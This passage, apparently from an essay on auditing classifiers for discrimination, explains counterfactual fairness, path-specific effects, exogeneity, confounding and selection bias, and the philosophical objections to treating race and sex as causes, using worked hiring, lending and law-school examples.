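The direct effect shows whether someone with the same file as a rejected applicant but a different sex would have got an interview. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, connect it to disparate treatment, the legal doctrine that prohibits using a protected attribute in a decision. According to a 2019 essay in the online magazine Phenomenal World, Judea Pearl cites a US employment case, Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, in support of a similar test. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and "everything else had been the same".

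Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act covers cases in which race or sex was one motivating factor among several, as well as cases in which it changed the decision. A switch rate of zero may therefore not settle a claim, because sex could have lowered an applicant's predicted probability without changing the decision.

The indirect effect measures how much the prediction changes through other features that the attribute influences. Plečko and Bareinboim connect it to disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group, often unintentionally. Employers can sometimes defend such a practice as a business necessity. At Berkeley, for example, 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted, but the gap vanished within departments. Women had applied more often to the competitive ones. Plečko and Bareinboim say that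 using gender itself would certainly be disallowed, but using the choice of department might be acceptable. A large indirect effect is a reason to examine the feature that carries it. The effect can differ from the group gap, which can also include the influence of confounders.

The total effect is a broader measure of whether this woman's prediction would have been different if she had been a man, with whatever experience she would then have had. Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to be the same. The employer may reply that it did not cause the difference in experience and needs experienced staff. Whether that is a good reply depends on the job and on who should bear the burden of earlier disadvantages, so it can't be decided from the size of the effect.

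### Allowing some paths and not others

An auditor will often accept some of the ways an attribute affects a prediction and reject others. Path-specific effects measure the attribute's influence along selected paths in the causal diagram. Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola explain in *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) that researchers turned to path-specific effects because they found the original definition of counterfactual fairness too restrictive. For example, a recruiter could fairly use education even if gender affects it, but using an applicant's given name as a proxy for gender would be discriminatory.

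Karvanen and colleagues' rule is to hold fixed the features that directly affect the true outcome, such as education when the outcome is job performance, and let other features respond to the changed attribute. Changing an applicant's gender may then change the name but not the education. An auditor who changed only the entry for gender could miss a classifier that used names as a substitute for gender.

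However, a feature can directly affect the outcome and still be a product of discrimination, as employment is in Kusner and colleagues' loan example. The rule would hold employment fixed, so the measured effect would leave out the employers' prejudice.

Okanović and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who lists the features that count as business necessities. A path is acceptable if it passes through at least one of them. In their example, an analyst asks a language model to write profiles of job applicants, including education, employment and salary. If the analyst accepts education, sex is allowed to affect salary through education, whether or not the path also goes through employment, but not directly or through employment alone.

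In an invented version with a job grade from 1 to 10 in place of employment, a model predicts salary in thousands of dollars as $S + 2E + 3J$ plus a constant, where $S$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $E$ is years of education and $J$ is job grade. Being a man adds 1 year of education and, separately, half a job grade. Each year of education also adds half a grade. Because every equation is linear, the effect along a path is the product of the numbers on its arrows.

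| Path from sex to predicted salary | Calculation | Effect ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1.0 |
| Through education only | 1 × 2 | 2.0 |
| Through job grade only | 0.5 × 3 | 1.5 |
| Through education, then job grade | 1 × 0.5 × 3 | 1.5 |
| All paths | | 6.0 |

If the analyst accepts the effect of sex that passes through education, the unacceptable part is $1,000 plus $1,500, or $2,500. To get the same figure for one person, the analyst keeps education as observed, recalculates job grade with the new sex, and then recalculates salary. Unlike multiplying along the arrows, this procedure also works for non-linear models.

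The analyst might prefer to accept job grade and not education. The unacceptable part would then be $3,000, which is easy to calculate here because every equation is known. With only a causal diagram and data, the calculation might not be possible. Under the model used by Okanović and colleagues, an answer is guaranteed if, for each feature on the accepted list, the list also includes everything that directly causes that feature and is itself affected by sex. Since education affects job grade, meeting this condition would mean accepting education along with job grade.

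### Leaving the attribute out of the classifier

Some developers try to avoid discrimination by withholding the protected attribute from the classifier. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, call this fairness through unawareness. They warn that it is unsuitable where other features reveal the attribute and where protected groups face structural barriers.

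In the hiring example, removing sex leaves $\text{log-odds} = -0.5 + X$. The direct effect is now zero whatever the test data, because the classifier no longer takes sex as an input. But if the woman had been a man, her experience would still have been 1 instead of 0, and her probability would have been 0.622 instead of 0.378. The total effect has fallen from 0.408 to 0.245, and all of it now comes through experience.

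Deleting a term from a finished formula also flatters the method. Developers normally train the classifier again without the column, and other features can then take over part of its role. For example, suppose half the applicants are men and that $U$ is independent of sex and has a variance of 0.25. If the developer uses least squares to approximate the original score from experience alone, the weight on experience becomes

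$$1 + 0.8 \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)}{\operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(U)} = 1 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.25}{0.5} = 1.4$$

The total effect of sex on the score was 1.8 in the original formula. Deleting the sex term reduces it to 1.0, but refitting the formula without that term reduces it only to 1.4. More experienced applicants are more likely to be men, so the refitted formula rewards experience partly because experience indicates sex.

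If a classifier has no field for the attribute, the attribute's direct effect is zero by design, so an audit should not report that zero as a finding. To learn more, the auditor has to change the features that the attribute affects, as Valério and colleagues did for the Florida defendants.

Adding the attribute as an input can even remove the total effect, as in Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example. With a weight of −1 on $A$ instead of 0.8, the log-odds become $-0.5 - A + X = -0.5 + U$, which does not depend on sex. The direct effect for the same woman is then −0.195, because a man with her limited experience would get a lower score than she does.

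The two standards can conflict. If the weights on sex and experience are $b$ and $c$, the direct effect on the score is $b$ and the total effect is $b + c$. Both effects are zero only if $b$ and $c are both zero, so a rule that prohibited both effects would prevent this classifier from using experience.

### The objection that race and sex cannot change on their own

These calculations treat sex and experience as separate, so that one can change while the other stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption for sex, race and similar social categories. They dispute modularity, the requirement in a structural causal model that each causal mechanism can change without disturbing the others. Without modularity, there is no clear way to hold one path fixed while changing another.

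Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an example. A causal diagram might have an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, or an arrow in the other direction. They consider both wrong because the relation is constitutive, meaning that the Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Similarly, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a different substance, not water without that atom's influence. They argue that sex is similar. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate the subject with men. In their view, those facts are part of what sex means in society, so a model that changes them while keeping "sex" the same no longer represents the same attribute.

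They also argue that the supposed indirect effects are what make the direct effect discriminatory. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would lack the particular wrong of sex discrimination, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and treated as unsuited to it, the same rejection would begin to look like discrimination. On this view, there is no reason to study the direct effect once every indirect effect has been removed.

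Kohler-Hausmann had earlier made a related argument about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and gets a free newspaper and a $50,000 loan. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that something can be a cause even if nobody can change it in practice, but finds it hard to say what a change of race would be. Race has affected a person's schooling, neighbourhood, speech and much else since birth, so a White Eddie Murphy who was otherwise the same at 23 is not a coherent possibility. Kohler-Hausmann compares asking how he would be treated to asking how a country would fare if it were Germany instead of Uruguay, with its history, language and institutions unchanged.

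In Kohler-Hausmann's view, paired tests, such as sending employers matching applications from Black and White candidates, can provide evidence of discrimination, but only together with the moral conviction that people with those credentials deserve the same treatment. That conviction does not come from the measured difference.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply such criticisms to counterfactual fairness and add two of their own. The first concerns what race is: there is nothing to change if races do not exist, and if race is a product of history and power, they doubt that it can vary separately from that context. They suggest that counterfactual fairness may have to treat race as a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. The second is that a counterfactual requires a judgement about which imagined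 world is similar enough to the actual one. Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina. Whether she would have got it had she not been Latina depends on how much of the rest of her life is kept the same, and people in different social positions may make that choice differently.

The argument about biology is unconvincing, since someone can hold that race is socially constructed and still ask what would follow if a person's social position were different. The similarity problem is more serious. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything about the person the same except race, although Kusner and colleagues also let the features that race causes change. But whoever draws the causal diagram still has to decide which features those are. Path-specific effects do not avoid the problem either, because the analyst still changes race at the top of the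 diagram and traces the effects down, a point made in another Phenomenal World essay.

### Changing one component of race

One option is to separate race into elements, such as names, neighbourhoods and dialects, as Sen and Wasow (2016) propose in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*. Researchers can change or compare some of these elements. One of the paper's two designs exposes people to a racial cue, and the other uses variation within a racial group to estimate the effect of one element.

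Kohler-Hausmann answers that this assumes the category keeps its causal properties when one of its parts changes. That is a good objection to claims about society. If the neighbourhoods of Black and White Americans became identical, we could not assume that race would affect health in the way it does now. The objection has less force against an audit of a trained classifier, because editing a test record changes neither society nor the classifier's weights, and every query runs on the same function.

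Changing a postcode measures the classifier's response to that postcode, given the rest of the record. It does not measure the effect of race as a whole, and summing the effects of several elements of race may not give that effect either. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer a way to decide when a result can be called an effect of race. They treat race as a summary of more detailed features, much as red is a summary of crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, changing an object from red to blue has the same effect whichever shades are involved, so it makes sense to say that redness causes the pecking. They put race and its components in separate models, linked by a rule that translates between them, so neither model has to hold race fixed while changing a part of it.

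The summary is exact only if every detailed change that amounts to a change of race has the same effect on the outcome. Mossé and colleagues also allow an approximate version, in which the average effect is close to nearly all of the individual effects. An auditor can check this by comparing the individual effects. Suppose changing the name on an application lowers its probability by 0.06, changing the university lowers it by 0.05 and changing the neighbourhood lowers it by 0.07. The average of 0.06 is then a fair description of the classifier's response to race. If the three reductions are 0, 0.02 and 0.16, the average is still 0.06 but isn't close to any of them, so the auditor should report each one separately.

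An auditor cannot use such a check to decide which features to include. Mossé and colleagues imagine a test in which a man and a woman apply for the same job in person, with similar résumés and answers, both wearing make-up and a skirt. One could say that the test isolates gender, because everything else is equal, or that norms about clothing are part of gender, so the clothes should differ too. Mossé and colleagues regard the choice as partly moral, because it depends on which differences in treatment would be wrong.

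### Changing how the decision-maker perceives race

Another reply, proposed by Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to study the effect of the decision-maker's perception of an applicant's race or sex instead of the effect of the actual trait. The change then happens at a definite time, the moment of perception. The applicant's education and experience came earlier, so researchers can hold them fixed without removing part of the effect they want to measure.

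However, the study no longer covers how those earlier differences arose. In a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that the approach depends on being willing to excuse the decision-maker for prior events. It therefore measures direct effects but not total effects.

Critics doubt that it succeeds even there. Kohler-Hausmann argues that employers do not assess a neutral applicant and then add race, because race affects how they interpret the rest of the file. Mossé and colleagues make a similar point about perceptions of names and education, and Kasirzadeh and Smart add that people disagree about what they perceive when they perceive race. The dispute matters legally because, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note, causal researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, so studies of perception could establish or discredit claims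 in court.

In a related proposal, the philosopher Weinberger treats a name as a signal caused by race, so that changing the name tests one path from race to the decision. Mossé and colleagues reply that this works only if education, wealth and social position are also signals of race and not parts of it. Race would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann set out to reject.

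The timing part of this reply works well for classifiers, since every feature is fixed before the record reaches the classifier. The part about perception needs more care because, according to Kohler-Hausmann, the method assumes that it does not matter how the decision-maker comes to perceive someone's race. An auditor can test a similar assumption about a classifier by indicating race with an explicit entry in one version of a record and with a name in another. If the predictions differ, the audit has measured responses to two cues, and neither response is simply "the effect of perceived race".

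### Claiming only that the classifier responds to an input

The most secure reply makes a weaker claim, that a classifier is a function whose inputs an auditor can set independently. The difference $f(1,x) - f(0,x)$ exists whatever race or sex may be, and an auditor can calculate it without deciding whether a person could have had a different race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept something close to this for human decision-makers. They say it is easy to imagine telling a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and then observing the decision. But they dispute that the result isolates the effect of being Catholic.

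This claim is enough to show that a classifier uses an entry for race and how much the prediction changes when the entry does. It is also enough for most spurious attributes. The colour of a bar in a test image, for example, has no social history, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection about social categories does not apply. But the claim covers only the direct effect. If the auditor says that a woman would have had more experience as a man, the result depends on a causal account of sex, and the objection applies again.

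Even the direct effect can depend on how the database describes people. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), an employer had dismissed a gay man. The US Supreme Court's majority reasoned that the employer would have kept a woman who was attracted to men, so the dismissal was sex discrimination. The dissenters replied that the employer would also have dismissed a woman who was attracted to women. Suppose a classifier rejects everyone in a same-sex couple. If the record lists the applicant's sex and the partner's sex, changing the applicant's sex turns a same-sex couple into an opposite-sex one, and the decision changes. If the record instead lists the applicant's sex and whether the couple is same-sex, the couple remains same-sex when the applicant's sex is changed, and the decision stays the same. The direct effect of sex is therefore large with the first record and zero with the second,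 even though the classifier makes the same decisions about the same people.

Not every altered record is worth comparing with the original. Mossé and colleagues warn that a résumé with only the name changed may describe an unusual group of people, or nobody at all. But they think an atypical comparison can still matter. For example, an auditor might believe that Black and White graduates of mostly White schools should get the same opportunities, even if few of those graduates are Black. That belief makes the comparison relevant, so the auditor should state it.

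Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend making such choices explicit. They list questions such as which view of race the analyst has adopted, whom the analyst consulted, and why the imagined person is similar enough to the real one. For the hiring classifier, an auditor could report a difference of 0.197 when only the entry for sex changes, and 0.408 when experience also changes according to a stated equation. Readers who reject that equation, or the idea that sex is separate from experience, can then ignore the second figure and still use the first.

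## Checking whether the attribute is exogenous

In the hiring example, the prediction difference of 0.408 relies on an equation in which being a man adds 1 to work experience. An auditor would normally estimate that increase by comparing men's experience with women's in the data. The comparison measures the effect of sex only if sex is exogenous, because otherwise something else could explain part of the difference. If sex is exogenous, the gap between men's and women's average predictions also gives the average total effect without any equations. If it isn't, the gap can be much larger than the effect, much smaller, or in the opposite direction.

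### Two uses of the word

Writers on structural causal models also call the background factors exogenous, because the model takes them as given and does not explain them. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, use the word in both senses. For the attribute, they adopt a 1998 definition by Galles and Pearl with two parts. None of the other features directly causes the attribute, and the background factors behind the attribute are independent of those behind the features:

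$$U_A \perp U_X$$

The fraud example had one background factor for nationality, $U_N$, and another for income, $U_I$. Both are exogenous in the first sense, even if they are correlated. Nationality is exogenous in the second sense only if $U_N$ and $U_I$ are independent. Suppose people from poor families are more likely to be immigrants, and also earn less for reasons unrelated to nationality. The two background factors would then be correlated, but the model's equations would be the same as if they were independent. An auditor who compared the incomes of locals and immigrants would attribute part of the effect of family background to nationality.

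### Why observing can replace intervening

If the attribute is exogenous, we can learn what everyone would be like with a given value of it by looking at the people who have that value.

1. In a model without loops, a person's features depend only on the attribute and the background factors, so $X = F(A, U_X)$.
2. Setting the attribute to $a$ for everyone produces the features $F(a, U_X)$, with $U_X$ distributed as it is in the whole population.
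3. Selecting the people who already have $A = a$ also produces $F(a, U_X)$, with $U_X$ distributed as it is among those people.
4. An exogenous attribute carries no information about $U_X$, so these two distributions of $U_X$ are the same, and so are the two distributions of features.

De Lara and colleagues prove this and extend it to counterfactuals. The features women would have had as men have the same distribution as the features of actual men. A classifier's average prediction is therefore the same for those counterfactual records as for actual men, and the signed mean difference equals the group gap when mediators are allowed to respond.

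Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, call the resulting property ignorability and compare it to a randomised drug trial. Because such a trial assigns the drug at random, the treated patients show how the untreated ones would have fared, on average, if they had taken it.

However, we can't tell from exogeneity which man's record is the counterfactual version of which woman's. Suppose a classifier gives two women scores of 0.3 and 0.7, and two men scores of 0.4 and 0.8. Both of the following pairings turn the women's scores into the men's.

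| Women's scores as men | Prediction differences | Signed mean | Mean absolute difference | Decisions that switch at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 becomes 0.4, 0.7 becomes 0.8 | +0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.3 becomes 0.8, 0.7 becomes 0.4 | +0.5, −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 of 2 |

The group gap fixes the signed mean at 0.1, but the mean absolute difference could be 0.1 or 0.4, and the switch rate could be 0 or 1. The auditor needs a causal model to choose between the pairings, or a substitute such as optimal transport, which matches the two groups while changing the records as little as possible.

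Many causal models assume the first kind of pairing. Silva contrasts $X = A + \epsilon$, in which a person's background factor stays the same when the attribute changes, with $X = A + \epsilon_A$, in which the person has a separate factor for each value of the attribute. If the factors have the same distribution for every value, no experiment could distinguish the equations, although they can lead to different conclusions about counterfactual fairness.

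### A gap that comes mostly from a confounder

Suppose a lender's classifier predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Let $A$ be 1 for members of a particular religion, and let $Z$ be 1 for applicants from a region where that religion is common. Half the applicants come from the region. Of these, 80% belong to the religion, compared with 20% of the other applicants. The predicted probability is

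$$\text{score} = 0.3 + 0.4Z + 0.05A$$

Changing an applicant's religion would not change where they come from, so it would raise the score by 0.05 for anyone who is not already a member. But 80% of members come from the region and only 20% of non-members do. The average scores are therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{members:} \quad & 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.67 \\
\text{non-members:} \quad & 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.38
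\end{aligned}$$

The group gap is 0.29, almost six times the effect of religion. The gap can also have the opposite sign from the effect. With a weight of −0.05 on religion, membership would lower a person's score, but members would still score 0.19 higher on average. With a weight of −0.24, the two averages would be equal, and an auditor who looked only at averages would miss a penalty of 24 percentage points.

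An auditor who knows each applicant's region can avoid the problem by comparing people from the same region. Members from the region score 0.75 and non-members 0.70. Elsewhere the scores are 0.35 and 0.30. The difference is 0.05 both times. In general, the auditor averages the differences within each value of the confounder, weighted by how common that value is:

$$\text{total effect} = \sum_z \big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid A=1, z] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid A=0, z]\big)\,P(z)$$

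Adjusting for $Z$ works only if $Z$ includes every confounder and no mediators. Adjusting for a mediator would remove part of the effect the auditor wants to measure.

### Splitting the group gap

The part of the gap that the attribute does not cause is the spurious effect:

$$\text{group gap} = \text{total effect} + \text{spurious effect}$$

For the lender, $0.29 = 0.05 + 0.24$, where 0.24 is the spurious effect. It equals the weight on region multiplied by the difference between the proportions of members and non-members who come from that region, or $0.4 \times (0.8 - 0.2)$. The spurious effect is zero if the attribute is exogenous.

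*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents software that calculates this split from a dataset once the user has listed the confounders and mediators. Its main examples use people's recorded incomes from the Adult census data, not a classifier's output. They measure how much more likely women are than men to have an income of $50,000 or less.

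In one analysis, they treat education as a confounder and weekly working hours as a mediator. The gap is about 19 percentage points, and the direct effect of gender is about 16. In another, the confounders are native country and "relationship", which records a person's position in the family, and the mediators are working hours and occupation. The gap is 17.36 percentage points, but the total effect is 0.53 points and the spurious effect is 16.83 points, or 97% of the gap. Almost all of the spurious effect comes from "relationship".

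Berarducci and colleagues interpret the small total effect as a sign that there is no substantial discrimination. That conclusion depends on relationship (a person's position in the family) being a confounder. Their software's network has arrows from the confounders to the protected attribute, but family position can hardly cause gender. Gender more plausibly affects family roles, which would make relationship a mediator, and most of its contribution would then belong to the total effect. The researchers do treat relationship as a mediator in a later example with race as the attribute. Education raises a similar doubt in the first analysis, since gender may affect how long people study.

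An auditor of a classifier would face the same choice when splitting a gap in predictions. The auditor should therefore give a reason why each listed confounder could cause the attribute or share a cause with it.

### When exogeneity is plausible

Sex is usually treated as exogenous because it is assumed to be a root node, a variable with no arrows pointing to it. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* that education and salary cannot cause a person's sex. The root-node assumption is useful because data alone often leave the direction of some arrows undecided. They prove that if the attribute has to be a root node, we can still identify which other variables are downstream of it and which are not.

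They applied this to the records of 395 students, with sex as the attribute and a mathematics grade as the outcome. Their method found four variables downstream of sex: workday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. When sex changed, the grade predicted by a model that used every variable changed by 0.76 on average. Removing sex from the inputs reduced the change to 0.25, and removing the four downstream variables as well reduced it to zero. The last result had to be zero because the researchers used the same diagram to choose the inputs and to create the counterfactual students. The last model may still depend on sex if sex affects a fifth variable.

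The root-node argument supports only half of the definition, since an attribute with no measured cause may still share a hidden cause with other features. This is a serious problem for race. A child's race depends on the parents' race, which may also have affected the family's wealth and neighbourhood, and through them the child's schooling. Fawkes and colleagues limit their formal analysis to birth sex because they find exogeneity a much less reasonable assumption for race. They regard the assumption as an approximation even for birth sex in a whole population.

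If an attribute has causes, an auditor could protect those causes too. A set of protected attributes is ancestrally closed if it includes every cause of its members in the diagram. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the reason for protecting causes with a rule that protects a person's race but not their mother's, which leaves a decision-maker free to discriminate by the mother's race. Zuo and colleagues give the example of religion and place of origin, as in the lending example.

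If the auditor in that example protects region as well as religion, they compare members from the region, who score 0.75, with non-members from elsewhere, who score 0.30. If region shares no hidden cause with other features, the difference of 0.45 between these groups equals the effect of changing both attributes. But it is no longer the effect of religion alone, so closure does not help someone whose complaint is only about religion.

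Fawkes and colleagues say that counterfactual fairness explicitly requires closure. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, says it never did. The definition allows a predictor to use an unprotected cause of a protected attribute, and the original paper only suggests that anyone who finds this odd should reconsider their list of protected attributes. Silva accepts some blame for the confusion, because the paper discussed closure under the heading "Implications". Since the definition does not require closure, an auditor cannot assume that the attribute is exogenous just because the goal is counterfactual fairness.

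### Who is missing from the data

Even an attribute that is exogenous in the population may not be exogenous in a dataset. Suppose sex has no effect on ability, half of all men and half of all women are strong students, and a law school's classifier gives strong students a 0.8 probability of success and weak ones 0.4. Among men, 60% of both strong and weak students apply. Among women, 60% of strong students but only 20% of weak ones apply, perhaps because people discourage women from studying law. Strong students then make up 50% of the male applicants and 75% of the female ones. The average prediction is 0.6 for men and 0.7 for women, even though changing an applicant's sex would not change the prediction for that applicant.

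Fawkes and colleagues examine this problem using the law student records from the original paper on counterfactual fairness. Treating sex as exogenous among applicants implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the admission test, and their results would have looked just like those of the women who applied. That would be plainly false for the 1950s, when few women had access to higher education, and they doubt it for later data too.

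They also prove that selection does no harm if and only if changing the attribute multiplies everyone's chance of entering the dataset by the same factor. The example fails this condition, because changing men to women leaves a strong student's chance of applying at 60% but cuts a weak student's from 60% to 20%. If the change had halved both chances, fewer women would apply, but the proportion of strong students among them would be the same as among the men who apply. When the condition fails, no model with an exogenous attribute and independent background factors can produce the right counterfactuals for the people in the dataset.

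The error can harm the people the audit is supposed to protect. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a disability that halves the time a person can study. Disabled people who still apply to law school are probably exceptional and would have done even better without the disability. But a model that treats disability as exogenous among applicants matches them with average applicants who have no disability.

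Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognise such candidates. If the causal model assumes that nobody would score lower without the disability, a disabled candidate will rank at least as high as a non-disabled candidate with the same score. This is correct, but the two may tie. If selection has left disabled and non-disabled applicants with the same average score, a model that estimates the disability's effect by comparing those averages will estimate it as zero, and the disabled candidate will get no credit. The auditor therefore needs evidence about people who never applied.

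Similar selection could affect the Florida defendants' records, which include only people the police arrested. If the police arrest members of one racial group for behaviour they overlook in another, race may be associated with other traits among defendants even if it is not in the population.

### Spurious attributes and edited inputs

Spurious attributes usually fail the test too. If an attribute correlates with the label but does not cause it, the correlation must come from something else, such as a common cause or the way people collected the data. Goyal and colleagues created the correlation in their pictures of bars when they chose the colours.

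An exception can arise if the recorded label is unreliable. Suppose race has no effect on whether people commit crimes, but the police record more of the crimes that one group commits. Even if race is exogenous, it is then spurious with respect to actual crime but correlated with recorded crime.

An auditor can still calculate $f(1,x) - f(0,x)$, the classifier's response when only the attribute changes. In the lending example, this is 0.05 for every applicant, however strongly religion and region are correlated. The auditor chose the attribute's value, so nothing in the applicant's history could have influenced it. Recolouring a bar works the same way, but software that edits more complicated images may have learned the correlation and may change other things along with the attribute.

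The auditor needs the assumption to make wider causal claims, such as that the attribute causes the group gap, or that a counterfactual record shows how a person's other features would have changed. Bob, the local with an income of 0.9, had a counterfactual income of 0.7 because, in the model, being local adds 0.2. Suppose locals do earn 0.2 more on average, but nationality causes only 0.05 of that and family background causes the rest. Bob's income as an immigrant would then have been 0.85. The prediction for an immigrant with an income of 0.7 would still show how the classifier treats such a record, but it would not be the prediction Bob would have got.

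### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

If the attribute is exogenous, every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. De Lara and colleagues prove this using the pairing of records. Each woman gets the same prediction as her male counterpart, and the counterparts together have the same distribution as actual men, so predictions for women and men have the same distribution. This gives the auditor an easy test, because a classifier that fails parity can't be counterfactually fair.

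The test is invalid if the attribute is not exogenous. For example, if the lender's score were $0.3 + 0.4Z$, it would be counterfactually fair with respect to religion, but members would score 0.24 higher on average than non-members.

The converse is disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that a trivial modification makes any predictor that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. They treat the predictor's output as the person's background factor, $u$. Parity ensures that $u$ is independent of the attribute, as a background factor should be in their account. Their new predictor returns $u$, which by construction does not change when the attribute does.

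Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three algorithms from the original paper on counterfactual fairness with simpler ones, using the law students' records and two other datasets. Two simple algorithms designed for parity did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objects that one of the three was not the original algorithm, which should use only features that the attribute does not affect. Rosenblatt and Witter gave it every feature except the protected attributes, because they thought unaffected features hardly ever exist in practice.

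Silva's main objection is that calling a number a "background factor" does not make it a cause. Whether a prediction would have changed depends on how the person's features would have changed, and the construction contains no information about that. Silva does find a special case in which parity is enough for counterfactual fairness. If $X = A + \epsilon$, with both variables normally distributed, a linear predictor that satisfies parity must be a function of $X - A$, which is the background factor $\epsilon$. But this result depends on the equation and fails if $X = A + \epsilon_A$.

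The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor that satisfies parity may not be counterfactually fair if someone specifies the causal model first. Their result applies when the analyst can choose the model afterwards. De Lara and colleagues similarly prove that any classifier satisfying parity will look counterfactually fair under some pairing of records. They present this as an ethical risk because a company could choose a pairing that suits its classifier, for instance by matching each woman with a man who has the same score. An auditor should therefore choose the causal model before seeing the predictions, and treat parity alone as weak evidence of counterfactual fairness.

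### Matching a group measure to the causal context

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* identifies three situations, and counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a different group measure in each. Parity is therefore not always the right measure to compare it with.

With measurement error, the attribute affects the recorded label but not the true one, as in the example of police records. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity. With selection on the label, the true outcome and the attribute both affect who enters the data. For instance, sick people and people of higher socioeconomic status may be more likely to have laboratory tests, so the attribute and the outcome become correlated among the people tested. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to equalized odds, which compares people with the same outcome.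 With selection on the predictors, the features and the attribute affect who enters the data, as when people choose a bank partly because of their finances. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of the outcome in every group.

The paper tests this on the Adult data with a simulated attribute that half the people had. For 80% of the people with the attribute, the researchers changed the recorded race to "Other". After adding each kind of bias in turn, they trained a predictor on the features and the attribute, then averaged its predictions for the two values of the attribute. They prove that this method is counterfactually fair in these situations. The table gives the remaining differences between groups.

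| Source of the bias | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Calibration difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the matching measure is close to zero. An auditor who checked the wrong measure would have rejected a counterfactually fair predictor. Parity fails in both selection rows because selection has made the attribute depend on the other features in the data, even though nothing in the population causes the attribute.

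The equivalences require some strong assumptions. The attribute must share no common cause with the features or the label, and its association with the label must be purely spurious. The second condition excludes cases such as Kusner and colleagues' loan example, in which prejudice makes members of one race more likely to default. The paper also assumes faithfulness, meaning that separate effects never cancel exactly. This is often reasonable for unadjusted data but much less so for a predictor trained to satisfy parity, because the training may have made two effects of the attribute cancel. Silva makes a similar point about a predictor in which the attribute's influence through $X$ cancels its direct influence. Passing the matching test is therefore better evidence if the developer did not train the classifier to pass it.

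### How much hidden confounding would change the result

An auditor who suspects a hidden confounder can work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the lender discloses only each applicant's religion and score. The auditor can calculate the gap of 0.29 but cannot compare people from the same region. If a hidden factor raises scores by $g$, and the proportion of people with that factor is higher by $d$ among members, then

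$$\text{total effect} = 0.29 - g \times d$$

The true values, $g = 0.4$ and $d = 0.6$, give an effect of 0.05, but the auditor does not know them. One option is to set limits on the effect. If experts think that $g$ is at most 0.4 and $d$ at most 0.6, but cannot say which group the factor favours, the effect lies between 0.05 and 0.53. The other option is to work out what kind of factor could explain the whole gap. A factor that raises scores by 0.4 would have to be 72.5 percentage points more common among members, and experts can judge whether such a factor exists. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) divides the field into these two approaches. It uses a single number between −1 and 1 to express the strength of the confounding, meaning the non-causal part of the association.

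In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) trace such calculations back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer, and adapt them to counterfactual fairness. In their law school example, race affects both college grades and admission test scores, and grades also affect test scores. They first fit the equations assuming that the background factors for grades and test scores are independent, and train a predictor that should be counterfactually fair. They then assume a correlation $p$ between the two factors, refit the equations, generate new counterfactual students, and measure how much the predictor's output changes with race. They repeat this for different values of $p$ to find the worst result within a chosen limit on $p$. An auditor can also start from an unacceptable level of unfairness and find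 the smallest correlation that would produce it.

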